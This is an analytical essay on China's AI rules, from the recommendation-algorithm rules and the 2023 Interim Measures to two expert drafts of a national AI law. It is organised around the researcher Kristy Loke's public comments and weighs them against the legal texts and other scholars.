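# Kristy Loke on China's AI regulation and frontier safety

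## Kristy Loke's work and the Chinese rules it describes

Kristy Loke researches how the Chinese state governs artificial intelligence (AI) and tries to foster it. Loke has spent most of their life in Hong Kong. They studied philosophy, politics and economics at the University of Warwick, took a master's degree in international and public affairs at the University of Hong Kong, and first worked in corporate finance and risk, covering Chinese technology companies. According to DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, Loke was a 2023 winter fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, and an affiliate of The Future Society and of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety. According to Loke's web page, they are now a research fellow at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

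Loke has commented publicly on Chinese regulation only a few times. The fullest comments are in Cartwright and Rhodes's *China's AI Revolution*, a two-part podcast interview recorded in late 2024 by two hosts living in China. The second part came out in January 2025. Loke also co-wrote *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a conference paper that compares 44 policy and company documents from the two countries. It has eight authors, with Siddiqui and Ibrahim as core contributors, so its statements can't safely be attributed to Loke alone. In summer 2026 Loke wrote one of the four commentaries in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a collection about the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Loke's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, a short piece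 for a news magazine, is more about national strategy than rules.

Preparing for AI's automatic transcript of the first part of the interview attributes some of host Matt Cartwright's remarks to Loke, including long stretches about daily life in Beijing and censorship.

Most of the AI rules China has in force govern what AI systems show to the public. Loke's comments bear on whether China's regulatory system also deals with frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and catastrophic risk (very large-scale harm through misuse or loss of human control). That is hard to judge without knowing what companies must do under the rules.

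### Laws, rules and standards

As of late 2026, China has no single AI law. A company's duties come from three levels of text. The highest level is national laws, which the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes. The most relevant here are the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, which Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, calls the foundational laws. AI is not their main subject, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* explains that they apply wherever an AI system handles personal information, important data or network security.

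Government departments also issue rules, which rank below laws but still bind companies. Most of what people abroad call "China's AI regulations" are rules of this kind. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content, leads the work, and other ministries co-sign. Departments can issue and revise these rules much faster than the legislature can pass a law.

Technical standards are the lowest and most concrete level. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, turns a general duty such as "carry out a security assessment" into sample sizes and percentages. Most of these standards are formally recommendations, but officials measure companies' applications against them, so a company that wants permission to open a service has little choice but to follow them.

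The word *anquan* (安全), which appears at all three levels, is hard to translate because it means both "safety" and "security". Translators render the title of TC260's main standard for generative AI as either "Basic Safety Requirements" or "Basic Security Requirements". English readers who see "safety" may think of an AI system escaping human control. Paul Triolo, in the collection by Graylin and colleagues, writes that the Chinese term has more often meant public safety and social stability, though Triolo saw signs at the 2026 conference that this was starting to change. Readers can therefore learn very little from the title of a Chinese AI document about which dangers its drafters had in mind.

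### Recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis

The rules on recommendation algorithms, which the CAC and three other bodies issued at the end of 2021, took effect on 1 March 2022. They cover software that decides what people see or are offered online through personalised feeds, rankings and search results, as well as systems that set delivery workers' schedules. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, traces the rules to 2017, when the Communist Party turned against the news apps of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Algorithms filled those apps' feeds, which the party saw as a threat to its power to set the public agenda.

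Much of the text addresses that worry. Providers must "uphold mainstream value orientations", and platforms must manually intervene in lists of trending topics so that they reflect official priorities. Officials addressed other concerns as the draft moved through the bureaucracy. Journalists and academics had documented dangerous conditions for food couriers, so the rules protect workers whose shifts are set by algorithms. A crackdown on big technology firms in 2021 led to bans on anti-competitive uses of algorithms and on excessive price discrimination. Providers may not design algorithms that induce addiction or overspending. Users gained the right to switch recommendations off, delete the tags that a platform uses to profile them, and ask for an explanation when an algorithm has a major effect on their interests.

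The deep synthesis rules followed in November 2022 and took effect on 10 January 2023. "Deep synthesis" means using algorithms to generate or alter text, images, voice or video. The rules targeted deepfakes, but according to Sheehan, the technology company Tencent popularised the blander term used in their title. Providers must keep the output within the state's content controls, prevent its use for fake news, and conspicuously label material that might mislead the public. Users must register under their real names. If someone edits another person's face or voice, the platform must prompt them to get that person's consent.

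OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the CAC and its partners finished the text. The text was broad enough to cover most generative AI, but its drafters had been thinking about faked videos, not a chatbot that answers any question. That gap led to the Interim Measures of 2023, the first Chinese rules aimed specifically at generative AI services.

### The algorithm registry

The recommendation rules also created the algorithm registry, an online filing system run by the CAC. It applies to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", meaning services that could sway what large numbers of people think or do. The developer reports how the algorithm works and which datasets were used to train it, and submits a self-assessment of its *anquan*. Once the CAC accepts the filing, it publishes a shortened version. Every later set of rules has reused the registry,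 including the deep synthesis rules and the Interim Measures.

The system is unusual because companies must file for each algorithm rather than for the company or product as a whole. In the second part of the interview, Cartwright read out a passage by Sheehan, which said that some companies had to make more than five filings for one app, each for a different algorithm. Sheehan infers that Chinese regulators think they need to understand individual algorithms, and perhaps intervene in them, to regulate well.

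Loke comments on the registry only in this reply during the interview. Cartwright and Rhodes recorded Loke calling the passage "absolutely spot on", then adding that it was a year or two old and that attention had since widened to include computing power. Loke was agreeing with a colleague more than offering their own analysis. At the time, Loke was writing a piece with Sheehan on proposals for an AI law.

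Loke offers no view on the other provisions of the recommendation rules, or on any part of the deep synthesis rules, in either half of the interview or in the 2026 commentary. In the 2025 paper, Siddiqui and seven colleagues jointly cite the recommendation rules for their duty to tell users how content is selected, and the deep synthesis rules for their call for industry to govern itself.

### The TC260 standard for generative AI

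The Interim Measures require public chatbots and similar services that could influence opinion to undergo a security assessment, but do not define a passing result. TC260 set criteria for passing in February 2024 in TC260-003, the "Basic Safety Requirements" mentioned above. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, succeeded it on 1 November 2025.

TC260-003 covers training data, the model and the running service. Its appendix lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing such as stealing trade secrets, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in fields where accuracy matters, such as medicine. Some requirements are common security practice. Siddiqui and colleagues note that a provider must disclose certain information about its model, train and run the model in separate environments,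 and continue to look for problems after launch. They also point to a separate standard on machine learning, GB/T 42888-2023, which calls for adversarial testing, where testers try to make a system fail. The test scenarios range from attackers who see only inputs and outputs to attackers with full control of the model's internals.

Loke does not mention TC260 in the interview or in the 2026 commentary.

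### How a chatbot reaches the public

Suppose a company called Qinghe (an invented name) has trained its own language model and wants to offer a chatbot to anyone in China. Its work under the standard starts with the training data. Before Qinghe collects material from a source, it has to sample it; if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful, that source is out. Qinghe then checks the data it has gathered and tests the finished model. It can do this itself or hire a third party. TC260-003 sets these marks:

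| What Qinghe checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | at least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, screened by keywords or a classifier | 10% of all the data | at least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions covering the 31 risks | 1,000 questions | at least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | at least 95% refused |
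| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | at most 5% refused |

So Qinghe can pass with 100 bad answers in 1,000. The test in the last row uses a bank of questions on subjects including China's political system, history and culture, and a model that refuses to answer whenever such a subject comes up will fail. TC260 evidently wanted chatbots that can talk about China in an approved way, which are harder to build than a list of banned words.

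Over-blocking happens all the same. Cartwright described asking a Chinese chatbot in English about the Old Summer Palace in Beijing, which British and French troops burned down, and watching it begin an answer and then shut itself off. Cartwright's explanation was that blocking anything slightly sensitive costs a company less than working out what the censors would accept. (This is one of the passages that the transcript gives to Loke.)

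Once it has its results, Qinghe applies to the CAC's provincial office. Its file contains the assessment report, the user agreement, its instructions to data labellers, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Provincial officials review the file and can test the model with their own questions before they pass the case to the national CAC. Qinghe can open the service only after approval. A company that builds its chatbot on someone else's approved model needs only a simpler local registration.

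Qinghe must also file with the algorithm registry, which is separate from the model filing. McLellan, Leung and Qu (2024), in *Regulating AI in China*, describe the model filing as a specific duty for generative AI services, meant to let regulators see what is on the market and step in if necessary. For the registry, Qinghe must file its algorithm and self-assessment within ten working days of starting the service, and then display its filing number. The model filing has to come before launch, which makes it much closer to a licence than the registry filing is.

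### Additions in 2025 and 2026

Since 1 September 2025 Qinghe has also had to label what its chatbot produces. The labelling measures, which widened the duty in the deep synthesis rules, require AI-generated content to carry a mark that people can notice and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Jimmy Rhodes, the other host, had said in the interview that Chinese music and video apps were already marking AI content more clearly than Western ones, but Loke did not discuss this.

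The legislature then amended the Cybersecurity Law, effective 1 January 2026. A new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI innovation and strengthening ethical governance, risk prevention and security supervision. Legal 500 notes that it sets no detailed duties for companies. The article matters because it gives AI governance a basis in national law, which departments can use to write further rules.

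Ethics review has also become more formal. Mayer Brown's *Artificial Intelligence a Brave New World* (2025) reports that the industry ministry, nine other central regulators and two national associations issued draft measures in August 2025. According to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, the rules that followed require every company, university and institute that develops AI to have an ethics committee, and let those that lack the expertise use an outside review centre. Projects that could affect public opinion or people's psychology, or that involve highly automated decisions, go to a government-led expert review.

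Another set of rules covers AI companions, which are services that imitate a human personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. According to the University of Cologne's blog on AI regulation, Article 2 excludes customer service, work assistants and study tools that involve no sustained emotional interaction, and Article 8 lists seven kinds of banned conduct. The rules would not cover Qinghe's question-answering chatbot, but they would apply if the company gave it a personality and sold it as a friend. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* reports that some major platforms have already suspended their role-play characters while they review what the new requirements mean.

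## The 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI

The CAC published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In July, the CAC and six other departments issued the final text, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Chinese central government, 2023), which took effect on 15 August. In *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, Zou and Zhang (2025) call it the world's first legally binding instrument aimed specifically at generative AI. Chinese departments often label rules "interim" when they expect to revise them, which lets them test an approach before the legislature passes a law.

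### Who must comply, and with what

The Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or similar content to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. Article 2 exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public, however capable the model is. Qinghe, the invented company from the previous section, could therefore train a model of any size and let its own staff use it for years without the Measures applying. They would begin to matter when Qinghe prepared to open its chatbot to the public.

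Article 4 requires providers and users to "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and avoid content that the law bans. This includes content that incites subversion or separatism, content that harms the nation's image, obscenity, and "fake and harmful information". The article also covers discrimination, intellectual property, privacy and accuracy. Providers must also train on lawfully sourced data, get consent or another legal basis for using personal information, spot-check data labelers' work, and keep what users type confidential. If the model produces illegal content, the provider must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report it to the authorities.

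Article 9 departed from earlier Chinese rules by making the provider responsible as the *producer* of what its model generates. Those rules had separated producers from platforms, and a platform was usually liable only if it knew, or should have known, about the offending content. Some Chinese commentators think the combined burden is too heavy. Zou and Zhang defend it, arguing that a provider's training and fine-tuning shape every answer, even though the user writes the prompt. That is a fair point, but they concede that a provider may bear most of the blame for content that a user steered the model into producing.

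Services that could sway public opinion must also pass the security assessment and file with the algorithm registry.

### What changed between April and July

The CAC took comments on its draft for a month, and the July text was much milder. The Library of Congress' legal bulletin *China* (2023) lists several of the changes, and Angela Zhang's 2024 law article *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* lists others.

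| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Reached beyond services offered to the public | Only services offered to the public in mainland China |
| Security assessment | All providers of public services | Only services that could sway opinion or mobilise people |
| Accuracy of output | Provider must ensure it | Provider must take effective measures to improve it |
| Illegal output | Provider must fine-tune the model within three months | Provider must correct the model; no deadline |
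| Misconduct by users | Provider must suspend or end the service | Provider may also warn the user or limit functions |
| Real names | Provider must ask users to register their identities | No such clause |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan (about $13,900) | None of its own; other laws' penalties apply |

Some of this softening was less significant than it looks. The Library of Congress reports that the CAC removed the language making providers responsible for the legitimacy of their training data, but Article 7 still requires data from lawful sources. The deep synthesis rules still have their own real-name requirement. Officials can still order a company to suspend its service, which would hurt any sizeable firm far more than the fine that was dropped. Article 20 of the July text also gives the CAC a new power to have other bodies use "technical measures" against foreign services that break Chinese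 rules.

The exemption for research and internal use was a real concession. So was the change on accuracy, because language models make things up and no provider could have guaranteed accurate output.

### Loke's reading

In the first part of the Preparing for AI interview, Loke singled out the accuracy clause. They said that officials had deleted a demand for complete accuracy because it "simply will not work for the needs of the industry". A weaker duty to make an effort at accuracy survived, but Loke's wider point still holds. They think the government wants to keep political control but also knows that innovation comes from private companies, so it relaxes rules that would make the business impossible.

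Loke described the Measures as asking developers, providers and users to meet the country's "socialist standards", which Loke explained as whatever censorship or other expectations the state already had. (The Measures in fact exempt developers who don't serve the public.) Loke said a company whose product could influence public opinion should take care to avoid the red lines. They called the document "very clarifying" and read it as the government telling industry that the old expectations still apply in the new era. They did not think it would stop companies from moving ahead.

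Zhang argues that such a message carries weight because Chinese officials and courts have wide discretion in applying the law and watch the leadership for hints about how to use it. When a harsh draft becomes a mild final text, regulators and investors learn which way policy is going. Zhang reads the July text as a sign that the parts of government that favoured AI development had prevailed over those that wanted stringent controls. But Zhang thinks the Measures protect the Chinese public very little, since they mostly restate existing law, a criticism Loke does not make.

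In the 2026 collection by Graylin and colleagues, Loke writes that Beijing has followed a "pro-governance and pro-development" approach since 2023. Loke says the Measures laid the groundwork for transparency before and after a model's deployment, with a focus on prohibited, harmful or politically sensitive material.

The text of the Measures supports this, though most of the transparency it requires is towards the state. Before launch, the provider of an influential service must complete the assessment and the filing. After launch, it must report illegal content, and Article 19 requires it to explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithms to inspecting officials on request. The public gets labels on images and video, a statement of what the service is for, a way to complain, and the shortened registry entry.

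### Two messages from the top, and the crackdown before them

Each time Loke discusses the Measures, they pair them with a different signal from higher up. In the interview, it is the official summary of the 28 April 2023 meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body. The summary called for attention to the development of general-purpose AI (the Chinese term can also mean artificial general intelligence), for an environment that favours innovation, and for guarding against risk. Loke considered it the government's strongest statement on generative AI up to then. In the second part of the Preparing for AI interview, they argued that it had come at "some political cost", because China was clearly behind and its leaders could have spoken of development alone. The meeting took place between the April draft and the July text, so it may have helped to soften the rules, although Loke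 does not claim that it did.

In the 2026 commentary, Loke refers instead to a message from the State Council, China's cabinet. By Loke's account, the State Council asked regulators to use a light touch, understand new risks as they appear, act promptly but ban only specific things, and avoid scaring off companies that innovate in good faith. Loke gives no title or date for the message, so it is unclear which document they mean. Article 3 of the Measures has a similar tone, giving equal emphasis to development and security and providing for "tolerant and cautious" management of services. But Article 3 is part of the rules, while Loke describes a message that accompanied them.

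According to Loke, companies needed to hear this because of the crackdown on technology firms that began in late 2020. In Zhang's account, it started on 2 November, when financial regulators issued draft rules on small online loans. The next day, the stock market debut of Ant Group, the world's largest financial technology firm, was called off. Draft antitrust guidelines for online platforms followed about a week later, and regulators of banking, data, education and many other areas then joined in. By 2022 the campaign had wiped more than $1 trillion off the value of China's big technology companies.

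Loke said that the crackdown had left some people scared of further interventions, and that trust takes time to rebuild. According to Loke, the government needed an "unspoken understanding" with companies that development was still a priority and they could go ahead, but had to put in the guardrails. Binding rules from the CAC, arriving just after such a campaign, could easily have looked like the start of another one. Zhang adds an economic motive, since growth was faltering in 2023, youth unemployment passed 20% that June, and investors were holding back.

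### Did the rules do no harm?

Loke's evidence that the balance has worked is the models themselves. DeepSeek-V3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 all appeared under these rules, and Loke concludes that governance has not prevented Chinese developers from "keeping up, and at times, leading". As a reply to people who expected the Measures to strangle the industry, this is convincing. (Keeping up here means staying close: the same commentary speaks of a frontier lead of a few months.)

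It is much weaker evidence that the rules do no harm. The Measures do not regulate the training of a model before it is offered to the public, so a strong model shows little about their effect. They also do not cover services offered only abroad, and Graylin reports that a growing share of Chinese laboratories' revenue comes from there, while text chatbots earn little at home. If the Measures do harm, it is most likely to appear in consumer products inside China. When Cartwright argued that the cost and risk of censorship push companies away from consumer apps and towards business customers, Loke answered that this was "definitely true to a certain extent", but named Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, as a company committed to consumers.

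Light enforcement could also explain the record. Zhang found that, as of early 2024, nobody had used the new AI rules to hold a Chinese AI company accountable for an infringement. Eleven firms had approval two weeks after the Measures took effect, and more than 40 models and applications had it by January 2024. Lawyers told Zhang that from late 2023 many companies only had to register their assessment with a local CAC office. The success of firms under a barely enforced rule doesn't show that full enforcement would be harmless. Loke does not distinguish between the two explanations, and the State Council message they cite, which instructs regulators to be lenient, makes light enforcement more plausible.

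### The price of leniency

Zhang argues that the lenient approach gives Chinese firms a short-term advantage but risks harm later. The government will probably act forcefully once a danger is clear, but the dangers of AI are uncertain, and the damage may be irreversible by the time senior officials see it. Zhang compares this with Beijing's late and damaging responses to Covid-19 and the 2021 energy crisis. The Measures also exempt industrial uses, experiments and internal systems, which widens the gap in oversight. The head of the search company Baidu counted 238 large language models in China in January 2024, when only about 40 had approval.

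Loke's work supports a partial answer. In the interview, Loke passed on a view from Chinese legal advisers that small, narrow laws are easier to revise as the technology changes and industry gives feedback. The Measures went from draft to final text in three months. But fast drafting helps only once regulators know what they are dealing with, and Zhang worries about harms that nobody recognises in time. Loke addresses that only by citing the State Council's instruction to "grasp emerging risks", which sets an aim without explaining how officials would achieve it.

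Enforcement in China also tends to come in bursts. Zhang describes campaigns in which many agencies act at once on a signal from the top, and some observers find AI enforcement similarly selective and uneven. The early treatment of chatbots fits this pattern. Officials told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT, and Apple had to pull more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store, while the leading domestic firms got their approvals quickly. Loke does not discuss this pattern in AI enforcement. Loke's "unspoken understanding" arguably makes the problem worse, since a company that relies on an unwritten promise has nothing to cite when officials change their minds.

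Graylin reports from the 2026 conference in Shanghai that Chinese developers already find the existing constraints burdensome and generally treat safety as a matter of compliance. This seems to conflict with the claim of leniency, but both can be true if companies must do a lot of work before launch and are rarely punished afterwards. Companies also have an interest in complaining. Loke's best reply is the accuracy clause, on which the government gave way after industry objected. This shows that officials will listen, but it doesn't settle whether the remaining requirements are worth the burden.

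The criticism that the rules chiefly serve censorship is harder to answer. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, argues that information control is a core design requirement of China's system. Developers must keep politically sensitive material out of the training data and filter what still gets through. In tests, leading Chinese models have refused or evaded questions about Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Taiwan. The controls can also affect products built on Chinese models abroad. Wang cites a Ugandan chatbot, built on Alibaba's Qwen-3, that repeated Beijing's preferred account of China and softened criticism of Uganda's own government.

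The Measures also include protections for privacy and against discrimination, so censorship is not their only purpose. But Graylin also found that Chinese regulators were concerned mainly with information security and political content. Zou and Zhang note that users have no stated right of appeal if a provider cuts them off for supposedly illegal content. Loke uses the word "censorship" themselves and doesn't dispute the description, and offers no defence of it on grounds of free expression or access to information. Their 2026 commentary focuses on the appeal of affordable, reliable Chinese models to developers abroad and doesn't discuss which topics those models may block.

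## The two expert drafts of a national AI law

A national AI law would rank above the departmental rules now in force. It could also cover activities they don't, such as training a model not yet offered to the public. Two groups of Chinese legal scholars have written unofficial drafts of such a law. A team led from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, released the Model Law in August 2023 and has revised it several times. A rival group, which includes the law professor Zhang Linghan, published the Scholars' Draft in March 2024.

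Loke compares the two drafts in the second part of the Preparing for AI interview, in their most detailed comments on Chinese regulation. Loke calls the drafts only "one" and "the other", but the details leave little doubt about which is which. At the time, Loke and Sheehan had not finished their joint piece on the subject. Some of Loke's descriptions match the translated articles exactly, but others need correcting.

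### From algorithms to computing power

Loke's comparison grew out of the passage by Sheehan that Cartwright read aloud. Sheehan wrote in 2023 that a government can start regulating AI from the training data, the algorithm or the computing power ("compute"). It can also set requirements for what the finished product does and leave the developer to work out how to meet them. China had started with algorithms, most clearly through its algorithm registry. Sheehan did not think China relied on that approach alone, since companies also disclose the sources of their training data and many content rules apply only to the result.

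Loke pointed to the draft laws as evidence that the focus had since widened, and explained that Chinese governance specialists follow foreign debates closely and borrow what suits them. In this case they borrowed from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which told American developers to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (the podcast's transcript garbles this figure). Loke said the size of the training run is a simple way to identify the most powerful models. Developers also know roughly how much compute a model will need before they train it, so a regulator can step in early.

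Only one of the two drafts had taken up the idea in the form Loke describes.

### The Scholars' Draft

*Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) creates a category called "critical AI". Under Article 50, this category includes AI used in critical information infrastructure, AI that significantly affects people's life, freedom or dignity, foundation models above "a certain level in terms of compute, parameters, and scale of use", and whatever other laws may add. A foundation model is a large general model on which others build products.

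Loke is right that compute helps decide what counts as high-risk, but "threshold" overstates its role, because Article 50 gives no number. The article also joins compute to two other measures with an "and", which suggests that a model must meet all three. On that reading, a very large model that its developer hasn't released would not meet the size test, because nobody outside is using it yet. There is a decent case for leaving a number out of the statute, since any fixed figure would become outdated as training methods improve. Under Article 61, officials would write the grading standards and adjust them as the technology changed. Until they wrote them, nobody could tell how many companies the category covered.

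The duties are more concrete. If officials notify Qinghe, the invented chatbot company, that its model is critical AI, it has seven working days to register. It must set up a dedicated security unit, name a responsible person, assess the model's risks at least once a year, report the results and tell users about risks it finds. It also needs an emergency plan, which it must activate as soon as an incident occurs, and it may shut the system down if necessary. Officials can test the model at random. If the model harms someone, Qinghe must prove that it was not at fault, whereas the draft does not presume fault for ordinary AI.

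Loke is right that the draft includes emergency plans and drills, but described them as duties on the most advanced AI. The draft applies them to all critical AI, which could include a fairly simple system that helps run a power grid, and under Article 62 the state organises the drills for companies. Loke is also right that oversight runs from the central government down to the counties, although Article 59 leaves the counties' powers to other regulations.

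### What "AGI" means in Article 77

Loke said developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have to invest in value alignment (making a system's goals and behaviour fit human values), run regular safety tests, monitor capabilities as well as risks, and report to designated bodies. Loke found the attention to capabilities especially interesting because researchers who worry about loss of control watch for sudden jumps in what a model can do.

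This is a fair summary of Article 77, but Loke presented the AGI duties as an extra layer within critical AI, and the draft does not link the two. Article 77 is in a separate chapter on special uses, alongside medicine and self-driving cars, and applies to every developer of the systems it covers.

The larger difficulty is that the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI". The translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology preferred "general AI", although they kept "AGI" in Article 77. They preferred it because Zhang and colleagues define the term in Article 94 as AI with "broad cognitive capabilities" that people can apply in many fields. That definition doesn't require a system to match human thinking, so an ordinary large chatbot would arguably qualify already, even one well behind the frontier.

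Loke did say that they meant "the more advanced AI by the definition", so they weren't claiming that the article was only about a future superintelligence, though a listener could easily have thought so. Read literally, Article 77 covers far more developers than "AGI" suggests and would apply from the day the law took effect. That breadth also makes it weaker evidence that the drafters had extreme risks in mind. The drafters also leave "value alignment" undefined, and because providers in China must already uphold official values, a regulator could give the term a political meaning.

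### Limits on courts and state bodies

Loke was struck that the scholars also wrote rules for the state. Under Articles 69 and 70, officials and courts may use an AI system's decision only as a reference, and people can opt out of AI in court work at any time. Article 76 says that AI-based social credit scoring must not infringe on equal access to public services.

Loke thought the group wrote these clauses partly to show policymakers abroad that China cares about safety as well as development. One of the lead authors, evidently Zhang Linghan, served on the United Nations' high-level advisory body on AI. Loke also cited a Chinese legal expert who wants China to have its own "name card" in international governance, which requires good rules at home. Loke thought the draft would bring China closer to the "global gold standard".

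The clauses restrain the state only modestly, and none bans a use outright. A company that seriously breaks the law could pay up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its yearly turnover, while a state body would be ordered to correct itself and its officials might face disciplinary action. The draft does not cover military AI.

### The Model Law and its negative list

The first version of the Model Law, translated in DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), centers on a "negative list" of products and services that nobody may develop or offer without a permit. A new National AI Office would write and update the list. To get a permit, a company must be a Chinese legal entity with a Chinese citizen in charge, and must show that it has qualified staff, technical safeguards and emergency procedures. The office would normally decide within 45 days. A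 company would have to apply again if technical improvements changed the risks of its system. Article 50 requires providers of listed products and services to make sure that people can intervene or take over at any time.

Anything not on the negative list needs only a filing within ten working days of launch, much like today's algorithm registry. Loke blurs this distinction by saying that less risky developers would also have to go through a licensing regime before publishing their products, "as long as they meet certain criteria". That is correct if the criteria are the negative list, but developers who meet them would not be the less risky ones.

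Because the permit covers research and development, Qinghe might need approval before training a model. The Interim Measures have no such requirement. Whether Qinghe would need approval depends on a list that doesn't exist. In Webster and Zhou's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, Jason Zhou of Concordia AI calls the draft "hazy" on which capabilities would count as high-risk, and Mingli Shi warns that a long or vague list could hold the technology back. A short list might leave out frontier models.

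Foundation model developers have duties under Article 43 whether or not they are on the list. They must manage risks to national security and the public, refuse service to customers who seriously break the law, and not abuse a dominant market position. They must also set up an independent body, mainly of outsiders, to supervise the model's development, and publish a social responsibility report every year.

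Loke mentioned most of this: the competition rule, accountability to the public, and transparency. They also said all foundation model developers would have to report their safety tests and results to the state. Version 1.0 requires somewhat less. Developers must test before release, and providers off the list include a self-assessment in their filing, but Article 43 itself doesn't require developers to hand over test results. Elsewhere in the interview, Loke described a Chinese legal institute that had studied the 2023 crisis on OpenAI's board and asked whether the law could require independent boards. Article 43's outside supervisors are a similar idea, and they predate the crisis by three months.

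### Is the Model Law stricter?

Loke called the Model Law "much more stringent" than the Scholars' Draft because it covers more developers and adds licensing, and also thought it more security-minded. Wang, Zhu and colleagues reach a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*, a paper from late 2024. They describe the Model Law as centralised and precautionary, and the Scholars' Draft as a flexible system in which the heavier duties begin only after officials designate something as critical. Several of them later helped write version 3.0 of the Model Law, so this description does not come from its opponents.

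| | Scholars' Draft | Model Law 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before development | None of its own; other laws may require a licence | Permit for anything on the negative list |
| Large models | Critical AI above an unspecified level of compute, parameters and use | Special duties for every foundation model |
| Regular checks | Yearly risk assessment for critical AI | Audit every two years for all providers |
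| Highest general fine | 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover | 50 million yuan or 4% of revenue |
| Regulator | Existing departments, with a coordinating mechanism | New National AI Office |

On the whole the comparison supports Loke, though the Scholars' Draft has the higher maximum fine and more frequent checks on critical AI. The gap between the drafts has also narrowed. Wang and colleagues note that version 2.0 of the Model Law added incentives such as tax benefits for companies that invest in safety. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, keeps the negative list but adds support for small firms, protection for whistleblowers and a "safe harbor" that limits liability for generative AI. Version 3.0 also introduces compute scale as part of the definition of a foundation model, using a figure that the national regulator would set and update.

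### Open-source developers

Both groups of drafters want to help developers who release their models openly. Loke traced this to American export controls, which showed China's leaders that others could cut the country off from technology it depends on. Open models keep Chinese developers connected to the rest of the world. They also let a small company build a product without paying to train a model from scratch.

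The Scholars' Draft goes furthest, listing "free and open-source AI" in Article 95 among the things to which the law does not apply. Loke accurately said that a developer who provides a model freely and openly takes on no legal burden, but did not mention how this affects the rest of the draft. The draft does not define "open source". If releasing a model's weights (its trained parameters) is enough to qualify, a free model as large and capable as any in the world could be exempt from the critical AI duties, the emergency plan and Article 77. In the interview, Loke named Alibaba's Qwen, whose weights anyone can download, among the world's leading open models. The frontier provisions that Loke admired might therefore not have covered some of China's best models.

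The Model Law began at the other extreme, with a version 1.0 that encouraged open-source platforms but gave their developers no relief. Qiheng Chen objected in the forum edited by Webster and Zhou that researchers with few resources could not keep up with the compliance work. Chen also valued open models as a check on dominant companies. The drafters responded in version 2.0, which added provisions on open source, according to Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024). Someone who gives away code modules and discloses their functions and risks would bear no legal liability. Someone who gives away a whole AI system could have their liability reduced or waived if they had a compliance system that met national standards and had taken safety measures.

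Loke preferred this approach, saying it "seems pretty sensible to me". The developer gets reduced liability only after meeting certain conditions. The reason given was that a model is hard to control once its weights are public, since anyone can change it and use it for good or harm. That concern is reasonable, but conditional relief only partly addresses it. The condition gives a developer a reason to build in safeguards before release, but a user who downloads the model can still remove them. If a model could do very large-scale harm, the important question would be whether the developer should have released the weights at all, not whether to reduce its liability afterwards.

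Loke's other suggestion, to treat frontier open models differently from the rest, came closer to that problem. They asked whether Meta, which makes the Llama models, should face the same rules as a model built by "my aunt, my friend", when the latter poses much less large-scale risk. Such a rule would meet Chen's objection by exempting the small researcher on grounds of capability, but it would need a way to tell which models are at the frontier. Rhodes had asked what happens when efficient open models reach whatever threshold the law sets, and Loke had no detailed answer. They suggested that governments discuss it, since people use Chinese models abroad and American ones in China.

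Meanwhile, Chinese judges have started to distinguish between those who provide open-source models and those who modify them. Just Security, an online law journal, describes a case in which the court held a company that modifies an open-source model for commercial use to a stricter standard than the model's provider. This is a sensible way to divide responsibility for copyright infringement and similar harms, but it does not single out the most capable models, which Loke wanted to do. Official guidance has moved somewhat closer to Loke's position. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the second version of China's AI safety framework pays much more attention to open-source models than the first did, because Chinese developers had released so many of them.

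### From draft to law

Loke was careful not to read too much into the drafts. Their authors were influential and had worked on legislation before, but nothing was final. An earlier case that Graham Webster recalls in the same forum supports this caution. Scholars from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote a draft privacy law in 2005 at the request of a government office. The effort then stalled for years, and little of their text is visible in the law that took effect in 2021.

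The official timetable for an AI law has slipped too. According to Global Times' *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023), the State Council planned to send a draft to the legislature in 2023. The State Council listed the draft again in its 2024 plan. The legislature's own 2024 plan was vaguer. Wang and colleagues quote it as referring to projects on the "healthy development" of AI, which were listed only for preparatory work. They saw this as a sustained commitment, but the vague wording proved a better indication of what followed, since China still has no national AI law in late 2026.

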